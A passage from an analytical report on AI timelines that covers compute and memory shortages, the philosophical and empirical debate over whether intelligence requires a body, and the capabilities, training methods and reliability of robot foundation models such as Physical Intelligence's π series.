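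Chips that can run models but not train them could free GPUs for training by taking over customers' requests. If half the GPUs had been serving customers, this would only double the compute available for research. The chips could help somewhat more with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because the model has to generate many answers during training.

### A tenfold saving on electricity

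The main promised benefit of neuromorphic chips is lower energy use, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A comment on the forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the cost of a 5-gigawatt datacentre campus at $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power infrastructure. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for five years would cost another $22 billion. Electricity would be about 10% of the total, close to the 9% for a single H100 in the previous section. It would be a smaller share of the cost of developing a model, which also includes salaries and other research costs.

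If electricity makes up a share e of the bill, a tenfold energy saving turns each dollar into

1 − e + e/10

With e = 0.1, this is 91 cents. A developer with a fixed budget could buy about 10% more computing, which equals three weeks of growth at the fivefold rate. Cutting the total cost tenfold would equal 1.4 years of growth.

Chips that use less power also need less cooling and fewer transformers. Even if the whole $60 billion fell by 90% along with the electricity, the total would fall only from $222 billion to $148 billion. The same money would then buy 1.5 times as much computing, which would move forecasts three months earlier. This estimate is generous because the machines would still need a building.

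### When power is the limit

This changes if a developer has money and chips but can't get more electricity. Chips that were ten times as efficient would then allow ten times the computing on the same grid connection, until something else ran out. Suppose the grid can power a million chips and the factories can supply two million. With the efficient chips, the grid could power ten million, but the developer could still buy only two million. Compute would double rather than grow tenfold, and the gain would be worth five months instead of 1.4 years. Money could also run out. At today's price per unit of computing, the equipment alone for ten times as much computing at the 5-gigawatt campus would cost $1.4 trillion.

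Power, chips and memory are all in short supply in 2026, but not equally. Forss (2026) reports in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that applications to connect to the British grid have risen from 41 to 125 gigawatts. He argues that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment, so the queue probably overstates how much power developers will use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a similar point about chips in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. He warns that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders, and that there are limits to how fast AI companies can deploy datacentres.

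Chipmakers are still selling nearly all they can make. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, reports more demand than her company can meet. But supply is growing quickly, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $96 billion to almost $108 billion in a single quarter.

Memory looks like the most persistent shortage. GPUs for AI need high-bandwidth memory, which competes with ordinary memory for factory capacity. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that AI datacentres will take roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in 2026. Micron, one of the three companies that make most of it, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that SK Hynix, another of the three, expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, when one of its new plants, costing $13 billion,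 will start operating. Shortages like this can end in a glut, a risk that Howell (2026) raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

The memory shortage is a stronger argument for some brain-inspired chips than their electricity savings. IBM's NorthPole needs no high-bandwidth memory and doesn't use the newest manufacturing process, so it could avoid the longest queues. But one large model needs thousands of these chips, so wafers could run short next.

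### How long it takes to build more

Developers cannot remove these limits immediately by spending more. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimated how long developers must wait for each kind of expansion.

| What has to happen | Scale of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
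| Building a datacentre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large datacentre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so long waits delay each later expansion. On the 2025 trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

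This is a rough estimate, and they think the added wait could be much shorter. xAI built its Colossus datacentre in 122 days, when one or two years would have been normal. Developers can also delay the effect on training by using a larger share of their chips for it. In 2025, Edelman and Ho thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two.

A new kind of chip would face the same delays. If it needed its own factory, it might take 4.5 years to reach the market in large numbers. If GPU efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years during that time, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about threefold unless the new design improved too. With compute growing fivefold a year, a threefold advantage equals around eight or nine months of growth.

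A new chip factory might also open too late to affect timelines. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will overtake human researchers in 2027, a factory started today would open well after that, and its chips could not bring the date forward. In Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown scenario, AI could not do tasks that take a person one month until 2033, so the factory could open in time to matter.

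## Language models without bodies: does intelligence need one?

The forecasts in the previous section depend on chips, algorithms and money, but not on robots. If intelligence requires a body, they leave out a crucial input. Language models are a good test of whether it does, because they have no bodies and learn mainly from text and images. Whatever they can do must be possible without a body.

### Stealing soda cans

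In the 1980s, most AI researchers wrote programs that reasoned with symbols. A typical program used a list of facts about boxes and positions to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was the wrong place to start. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, rather than rely on typed input and output.

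Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's group, wandered around offices and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. It had no central plan, and its behaviour modules did not exchange messages. One module used a laser to find a can and drive the robot up to it. The arm began to reach when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert could therefore take a can that a person handed to it, without any extra programming. Brooks concluded that a robot hardly needs an internal description of the world if it can keep checking the world itself.

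Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, so 84% of the history of life had passed before vertebrates existed. Writing is less than 5,000 years old, which covers only the last 0.00014% of that history. He inferred that moving around and staying alive are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple to add afterwards.

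He seems to have been right that movement is harder to engineer than reasoning, but that doesn't mean engineers have to follow evolution in building bodies before reasoning. Evolution had to start with bodies because an animal can't survive by reasoning alone. It also had nothing to copy, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of people who have bodies, so it may pick up much of what they know without repeating their experience.

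Brooks considered whether AI could skip straight to symbols, and rejected the idea because robots that relied on symbols worked less well than his. That is good evidence about robots, but a system that never leaves a server doesn't have to avoid walls. Brooks accepted that his hypothesis was empirical and that evidence should decide it. (His 2025 argument about touch, which concerns humanoid robots, comes up in a later section.)

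### The Chinese dictionary

In the same year, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how symbols could mean anything to a computer. He compared a program that manipulates symbols only by their shapes to a person trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters the person doesn't understand, and never to anything outside the dictionary.

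According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's proposed solution was that the mind first copies what the senses receive and then reduces those copies to the features that distinguish one category from another. These categories give meaning to a basic set of words, and combining those words gives meaning to the rest. In his example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can understand "zebra" from a description.

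The zebra example also limits the argument, because most words don't need their own sensory experience, and a camera might be enough for many of those that do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, not neural networks like today's language models.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller extended the criticism to language models, predicting that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence. Their prediction is about ability, so test results can count against it. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they perform so well because language at a large scale has constraints of its own, which the models can exploit. If he is right, the models may not mean what they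 write, but that would not delay the cognitive milestone.

### Artificial beavers

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed an embodied Turing test as a goal for AI research. To pass, an artificial animal has to act in the physical world as skilfully as the real one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The researchers wanted to move attention from language and games to the abilities that all animals share, which evolution has had more than 500 million years to refine.

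Passing this test would be a big step towards the physical milestone, but a system could fail it completely and still do a tax lawyer's job. Zador and colleagues recommend the test as a roadmap for the next generation of AI, which does not imply that it is the only route. Neuroscientists still recommend something similar, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) includes prediction through interaction among the principles for its research roadmap.

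### What a four-year-old has seen

One of Zador's coauthors, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, has a more quantitative argument. In 2024 he compared the text used to train a large language model with what a child sees in its first four years:

text: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

By these figures, the child has received about 58 times as much data as the model, a figure LeCun rounded to 50. He concluded that AI cannot reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

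The ratio depends heavily on the figure of 10 bytes a second for each fibre of the optic nerve. At one byte a second, the ratio would be about six. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of staring at a wall adds 72 gigabytes to the child's total, as much as 36 billion tokens of text. A system can learn from repetitive data what normally happens next, but it learns less from an extra byte of that data than from an extra byte of varied text.

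Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of LeCun's 10^15 bytes of visual data. They still have touch and hearing, so their example doesn't show that a mind can do without senses.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. A child learns to talk from far fewer words, perhaps partly because the child has experienced the things the words refer to. If so, having a body makes learning more efficient, but an AI developer can make up for less efficient learning with more text.

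LeCun's argument is about visual input, which cameras can provide. If he is right, developers need a lot of video, but not necessarily robots.

### A thinker with no senses

The philosopher David Chalmers takes on the strongest version of the claim, that nothing could think without ever having had senses. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his argument works equally well against theories that tie thought to movement. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues roughly as follows:

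1. We can conceive of an AI with no senses that thinks about arithmetic, and proves, say, that there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless there is a particular reason why not.
3. The reasons on offer show at most that some thoughts depend on the senses, the body or the environment.
4. So thinking without senses is possible.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Someone who has never seen red may not fully understand the concept "red", but it is much harder to see why anyone would need eyes to understand the concept "two". The second step is more open to dispute, because something can seem possible merely because we don't understand it well enough. Chalmers allows that researchers might discover a hidden connection between thinking and sensing, though he thinks no current theory gives good reason to believe in one. He also thinks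 it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never learn to think.

He accepts that such a thinker could not fully grasp concepts like pain, dancing or riding a bicycle, and perhaps not space. But being able to read would help a lot. A system that knew Barack Obama only from text could still think about him, because the word "Obama" in that text traces back to him.

Chalmers's argument is therefore compatible with the claim that bodies matter for some concepts, including many that manual workers use. It also doesn't show whether training on text is a practical way to build a thinker, so we can't base a forecast on it alone.

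In the January 2026 preprint *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan define intelligence by four properties and argue that a system without a body can have all of them. Most of the properties require grounding, by which they mean consistent links between symbols and something outside the symbols, which can be digital. For example, a program that writes code can run it to test whether it works.

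| Property | Does it require grounding? | How a system without a body could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, to rank some situations above others | A complex enough goal in a digital environment |
| Prediction | No | Language models already predict text |
| Understanding causes | Yes, by acting and seeing what changes | Language models that use software tools |
| Learning from experience | Yes, to tell good results from bad | Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

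Whether intelligence needs a body depends on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan checked their four properties against five published definitions of intelligence, none of which mentions a body. But one of the five requires success "in a wide range of environments", and it isn't obvious why that range should exclude physical environments such as kitchens.

The premise about causes is also weaker than it looks, because a software tool usually follows rules that people wrote, and an agent that learns those rules may learn nothing about why a full glass spills. The premise about motivation seems safer to rely on in a forecast, since an AI system can do useful work towards goals that people set.

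Ma and Narayanan then imagine an agent that earns money online by fixing code and selling small programs. A person transfers money, passes identity checks and gets past websites that block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the agent. Because the agent still depends on a person's body for a few tasks, it would not reach the self-sufficiency milestone, but it would be close to the cognitive one.

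They do expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies, because a digital environment as rich and consistent as the real world is hard to build. That expectation looks doubtful, since developers have so far gone much further with software agents than with robots. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects move and balance. This is more plausible, and if it's true, the physical milestone will need data from robots.

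### Rating a flower

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defends the more moderate view that having a body gives people mental structures a system cannot acquire from language alone. Psychologists can look for those structures by comparing how people and models describe the same words.

Xu and colleagues did this with about 4,442 words. They used existing ratings in which thousands of people had judged, for instance, how exciting a word was, how much they experienced the thing it named by smell, and how much by moving their arms. They then gave four language models the same instructions. For each kind of rating, they checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no good evidence that the model's ratings matched less closely.

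| Kind of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, imageability and similar | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Six senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movements of five body parts | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models did worst on movement, as the moderate view predicts. However, GPT-4 did far better than the other three, although none of the four had a body. GPT-4 had trained on images and GPT-3.5 had not, and the more closely a kind of rating was related to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on it. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in the improvement from Google's PaLM to Gemini. GPT-4 also improved on ratings of touch. It differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not account for all of the improvement, but the pattern suggests that training on images can replace some bodily experience.

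More text can also replace some bodily experience. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of words, then compared how the model and people arrange concepts by similarity. On English words, the correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the model's ratings for movement.

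Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less, so the model trained on ratings may partly have learned how to fill in a rating scale. It also learned from people who had smelled the flowers, so its data still had to come from someone with a body, even though the model didn't need its own.

These models are old, but newer ones still differ from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. A person might connect "art" with a painting or a feeling of awe. The models listed more associated words and fewer emotions than people did. The correlation between their answers and people's never exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models did no better.

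When the researchers asked the models directly how strongly a word was related to touch, emotion or space, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people. Larger models did do better on this task. The models seem to have most of the relevant knowledge, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

These studies are decent evidence that models without bodies have somewhat different concepts from ours, but poor evidence that the models are less capable, because none of them included tasks that required using the concepts. A model that associates "justice" more with "court" than with anger may be just as good at drafting a contract.

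Language can also preserve spatial relationships. Chalmers cites experiments by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which language models trained on text about colours and directions arranged them in almost the same way as models also trained on images. Knowing that east is to north as south is to east would help in reading a map, but it would not enable a robot to grip objects reliably.

### Puzzles and proofs

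Tests of performance are more directly relevant to timelines. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. It therefore tests learning through action and perception, as Brooks wanted, but without a physical world. People can solve all the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5% or less.

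In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores, from the same day, differ because of the harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and manages what it remembers of earlier moves. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and the higher one from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

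The 62.7% score is the fairer one for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9% score is also relevant to whether a system without a body can learn this way, because the software around the model isn't a body either. Both scores are evidence against the claim that learning by acting requires the physical world. However, the puzzles are much simpler than the physical world, with only a few colours and no friction, and the foundation does not claim that Astra is human-level general AI.

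Chalmers's imaginary thinker began with mathematics, a field in which AI has also made great progress. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that those without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors.

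Brooks's hypothesis is now hard to defend as a claim about all intelligence. He excluded systems with typed input and output, and such systems now do mathematics that few people can. Defining real intelligence as grounded in the physical world would keep the hypothesis true, but it would then no longer predict anything about what AI can do. A weaker version, that some part of skilled desk work needs physical experience, could still be true. An example might be an engineer's sense that a drawing shows a part nobody could assemble. None of these results tested physical skills, so they don't count against the claim that such skills require physical data.

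### Learning physics from video

Video might supply some of that data. A world model is a system that predicts how a scene will change, and a robot can use one to predict the results of an action before taking it. LeCun has long argued that world models are a better route to human-level AI than language models.

He and his former colleagues at Meta built a series of them called V-JEPA. During training, the software hides parts of a video, and the model predicts a compressed summary of what those parts contain. It doesn't predict every pixel, since nobody could predict each leaf on a tree.

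Garrido and colleagues tested one of these models in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), using a method psychologists developed for babies. They showed it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. The model passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. It got 98% of the pairs right on one benchmark and 62% on a harder one, while guessing would score 50%. The language models with vision that they tested scored close to 50%, although those models were from 2024. The result supports Ma and Narayanan's view that a system can learn some physics by watching, and weakens the claim that it has to touch things first.

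Acting is harder to learn from video, because a video seldom shows which command produced which movement. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, first trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To move an object, it received a picture of the goal, predicted the results of many possible movements, chose the movement whose predicted result was closest to the picture, and repeated this after each step. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen.

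Only about one hour in 16,000 of the model's training involved a robot. This suggests that, at least for simple tasks, video can greatly reduce the need for scarce robot data. But picking up a cup and putting it down is much simpler than plumbing, and a success rate of 80% would be too low for a waiter.

A million hours is also more than 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, yet the child is much better with its hands. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the video has a lower resolution than the child's eyes and the model is far smaller than a brain. Still, too little visual data can't be the whole problem. The child has spent much of those 16,000 hours grabbing, dropping and chewing things, and a video would not show how hard it squeezed them.

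## Robot foundation models: what they can do and how they learn

Video alone is not enough, so robot developers also record robots at work. Many now use both kinds of data to train a robot foundation model, a large neural network that first learns from broad data and then adapts to particular robots and tasks. A common type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. As Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains, it takes in text, images and the robot's state and outputs movements.

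Google made the first VLA, RT-2, in 2023 by taking a language model that could read images and training it to produce robot actions as well. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coke near framed photos of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she had never appeared in any robot data. The model had learned from internet data what she looks like and from robot data how to move a can, and it combined the two.

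### From a command to a movement

The company Physical Intelligence has published a series of VLAs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the one from April 2026, which has about 5 billion weights. If someone tells a robot to peel vegetables, this is what happens:

1. A high-level model reads the command, looks at the scene and writes the next small step, such as "pick up the peeler".
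2. A separate image model draws what the cameras should see once the robot has done that, with the peeler in its gripper. It draws a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds. (The system can also run without these pictures.)
3. The main part of the VLA takes in the text, the drawn pictures, the positions of the joints and up to four camera views, each with up to six frames from the last few seconds.
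4. A smaller network attached to it, called the action expert, puts out a chunk of 50 movement commands. Most of the robots follow 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second.
5. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new chunk based on what the cameras see by then.

The robot therefore gets 50 commands a second but only two or three new plans. It can't freeze while the model computes the next plan, so it keeps following the old one. To prepare the model for this, the researchers simulated delays of up to 12 commands, or 240 milliseconds, during training.

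The prompt also specifies how the robot should do the job, with a quality of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, no mistakes, and a set speed, given as the length of the whole attempt. In the paper's example, that length is 8,000 steps, or 2 minutes and 40 seconds at 50 steps a second.

### Turning noise into a movement

Earlier VLAs mostly chose each movement from a fixed set of values, much as a language model chooses words. That made fast, delicate work difficult. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used flow matching instead, a method from image generation. In training, it takes a recorded movement A and some random noise ε and mixes them:

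A^τ = τ · A + (1 − τ) · ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network sees the mixture and the camera images, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

direction = A − ε

To produce a new movement, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in ten small steps. Suppose the correct value for one joint is 0.8 and the noise starts at −0.4. The direction is the correct value minus the noise, or 1.2 (the paper prints this with the sign reversed). Each step adds 0.12, so the value reaches 0.8 after ten steps. In π0, a chunk contains 50 commands with up to 18 numbers each, so the network moves up to 900 numbers from noise to their final values together.

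This is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. Suppose half the demonstrations go round a cup on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A network trained to minimise its average squared error would learn to go down the middle (0) and knock the cup over. With flow matching, the robot goes right if the starting noise is above zero and left if it is below. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, a value of 0.3 at τ = 0.5 comes from a right-hand demonstration about 77% of the time, so the predicted direction leans right. At τ = 0.8, the same value almost certainly comes from a right-hand demonstration.

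### From π0 to π0.7

π0, from October 2024, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Physical Intelligence's own recordings covered seven kinds of robot and 68 broad tasks, such as clearing a table. Black and colleagues compared the model with two earlier ones on five tasks, with ten attempts each. π0 did best on all five and was nearly perfect at folding shirts. It had also trained for longer than its rivals, but a version with no more training steps than they had still beat them.

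The researchers trained π0 further on demonstrations of each new task. With broad pretraining, it sometimes scored twice as high as when it was trained from scratch. The best of the older systems had no pretraining, which suggests that pretraining had not helped robots until then.

The next model, π0.5, learned in many more places. *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment of robots for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), says the model was trained on data from about 104 homes. *π0.5* (2025) reports tests in three other real homes, where robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The model did almost as well as one trained in the test environments, according to Rivière and Denain, though it often failed on the first try.

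A robot that only copies people doesn't learn from its own mistakes, so in November 2025 Physical Intelligence added reinforcement learning. By the company's measurements, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The result, π*0.6, was a set of specialist models, each trained further for one kind of job.

π0.7 does the specialists' jobs with a single model. Ai and colleagues trained it on the specialists' attempts as well as on clumsy demonstrations and outright failures. Normally this would be a bad idea, because the model would learn an average of good and bad technique. But they labelled each attempt with its speed, quality and mistakes, so the model could learn what a poor attempt looks like, and the prompt could then ask for a good one. π0.7 roughly matched the specialists on making espresso, and it folded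 laundry and built boxes faster than they did.

The more surprising results concern transfer, a robot's ability to handle things it did not train on. The researchers had the model fold T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as ten experienced operators who controlled the arms remotely and had also never folded shirts with them (80.6%). The model adapted its technique to the bigger arms by gripping the cloth from straight above, whereas people had mostly tilted the grippers of the smaller robots it had learned from.

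π0.7 also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the team had collected no robot data, while a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained the high-level model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the job without a coach about as well. This is a cheap way to teach a robot, since nobody has to operate its arms.

Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, while rates for familiar ones are often above 90%. They admit that it is hard to tell what is really unfamiliar in such a large dataset. For instance, the team's own data contained no examples of the robot using an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in human videos and in other groups' recordings.

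Physical Intelligence had released no numbered successor by late October 2026, but it had started letting other companies adapt its latest models, which it doesn't name, to their own robots. In one example from Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a company's wheel loader fills a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. In another, a different company's robot smooths the edges of spacers that go into robots like itself, after four days of work with the model. The examples show that the models can be used widely, but they don't include success rates, so it's unclear from them how well the models work.

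Most of these robots relied on a model running in a datacentre. A robot that can use a remote model doesn't need an efficient chip on board, which further weakens the case for neuromorphic chips in robots. However, some of the companies had trouble with their network connections.

Investors seem convinced by robot foundation models. Physical Intelligence, which has no revenue yet, is reportedly in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation (Dina, 2026).

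### What works outside the lab

Rivière and Denain finished their assessment two months before π0.7 came out. For each task, they asked how reliably and how fast the best robot could do it, and whether anyone had shown that it could cope with new objects or places.

| Task | Reliability | Speed compared with a person | Shown with new objects or places? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving warehouse goods | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Similar or faster | Many kinds of item, in settings designed around the robot | In commercial use |
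| Sorting packages | About 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | No | Works in the lab |
| Folding laundry | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Usually 5 to 10 times slower | Yes, 50 new items in a new home | Works in the lab |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | No | Serious limits in the lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | No robot has done the whole job | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Partly | Serious limits in the lab |
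| Assembling furniture | Only fragments of the job | Unknown | No | Early research |

The numbers vary in quality. The warehouse number comes from interviews with roboticists, and the package number is a claim by the robot's maker, Figure, though the company published the whole hour uncut. Construction Physics reports that Figure has since shown its robots sorting packages for hours at a time.

The strongest evidence that robots can handle cloth for long periods comes from DYNA Robotics. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. But household laundry varies much more in shape than napkins and towels do.

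Physical Intelligence's "Olympic" tasks show how a demonstration can mislead. A roboticist had proposed the tasks, which include turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, as a very hard test, and the company attempted them within months. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected some of the tasks to require a sense of force, but the robots managed with cameras alone.

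That is impressive, but the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average. In the videos, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain infer that it had trained on those particular locks, whereas a person who can open one front door can open nearly any other.

They conclude that transfer is the main obstacle to using robots more widely. Warehouse picking succeeds because the company can arrange the warehouse to suit the robot, and nobody will do that with a kitchen. Navigation is also ahead of handling objects, because a delivery robot can usually be ten centimetres off course without a problem, but a hand that misses a glass by that much has failed. π0.7 shows real progress on transfer, but a robot that fails one new task in three or four is still not much use in a stranger's home.

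Rivière and Denain worry less about speed, although robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They point out that a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person can match an eight-hour shift, but one ten times slower would do only a quarter of it. Slowness hardly matters at home, where the laundry can take all afternoon, but it matters a lot more for the physical milestone because it makes each job more expensive.

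### Ninety-five percent, ten times

A success rate of 95% sounds close to finished, but most jobs consist of many steps. If every step has to work and failures are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so the robot fails at four jobs in ten.

| Success per step | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
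| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Rivière and Denain think a general household robot would find a large market at around $20,000 if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. For a ten-step chore, that requires about 99% reliability on each step. Going from 95% to 99% per step means eliminating four-fifths of the failures.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can notice a mistake, such as a dropped sock, and try again. With one retry at each step, a robot that succeeds on 95% of attempts completes each step 99.75% of the time (1 − 0.05²) and all ten steps 97.5% of the time. This is probably why a robot that often fails on the first try can still tidy a bedroom. Retrying doesn't help if the first failure ruins the job, as burning the onions does. Rivière and Denain rate cooking among the hardest household tasks partly for this reason.

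Failures also tend to cluster. If a robot can't handle the lighting in one kitchen, it may fail at every step there and at none in the kitchen next door. In the extreme case, a robot that does everything right in 95% of kitchens and nothing right in the others completes 95% of ten-step jobs, rather than the 60% expected if each step failed independently.

### Twelve percent of household tasks

The most widely quoted figure on household robots implies a success rate of about 12%, much lower than any in Epoch's assessment. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the survey's finding that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks.

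The figure appears to come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household chores that runs in simulation. If so, it measures how well robot software completes whole chores in virtual homes, not how often robots that people can buy fail. The headline also makes the robots seem worse than they are, though they still perform poorly, because long chores lower the scores. A robot that gets 81% of its steps right would complete only 12% of ten-step chores.

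π0.7's 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show that robots have improved fivefold since then, because Ai and colleagues used different and mostly shorter tasks, in real rooms, and chose them themselves. Comparisons like this are a general problem in robotics. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that testing a robot takes either large simulations or real hardware, and that after every attempt with a real robot somebody has to put the objects back. Popular benchmarks also attract cheating. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot models, and some teams signed up as judges but often didn't finish the comparisons they were assigned.

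### The data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable store of robot movement data exists. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that the text and images used to train a large model would take a person about 100,000 years to read and look at. π0's 10,000 hours of robot data amount to a little over one year, so by this measure the large model had nearly 90,000 times as much data.

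Robots probably don't need to close the whole gap. A VLA starts from a model that can already recognize a peeler, so it only has to learn how to use one. Hours are also as crude a unit as the bytes in LeCun's comparison, since a robot learns less from an hour of folding the same towel than from an hour of varied housework.

The most direct way to get more data is teleoperation. For a typical "Olympic" task, someone operated the robot through the job hundreds of times. Collecting 100,000 years of recordings this way would take 100,000 people more than four years of full-time work. At an assumed $30 an hour, their wages would come to about $26 billion, plus the cost of the robots. That is a lot for a robotics company, but less than a fifth of what the computing equipment for a single 5-gigawatt datacentre campus costs. Developers could probably raise the money if they knew that this much data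 would give them robots that could do most manual work, but they don't know that, so the evidence on scaling is very important.

Transfer between robots makes teleoperation cheaper, because people can record data on light, inexpensive arms and use it to train models that control heavy industrial ones. π0.7 used this kind of transfer to handle T-shirts.

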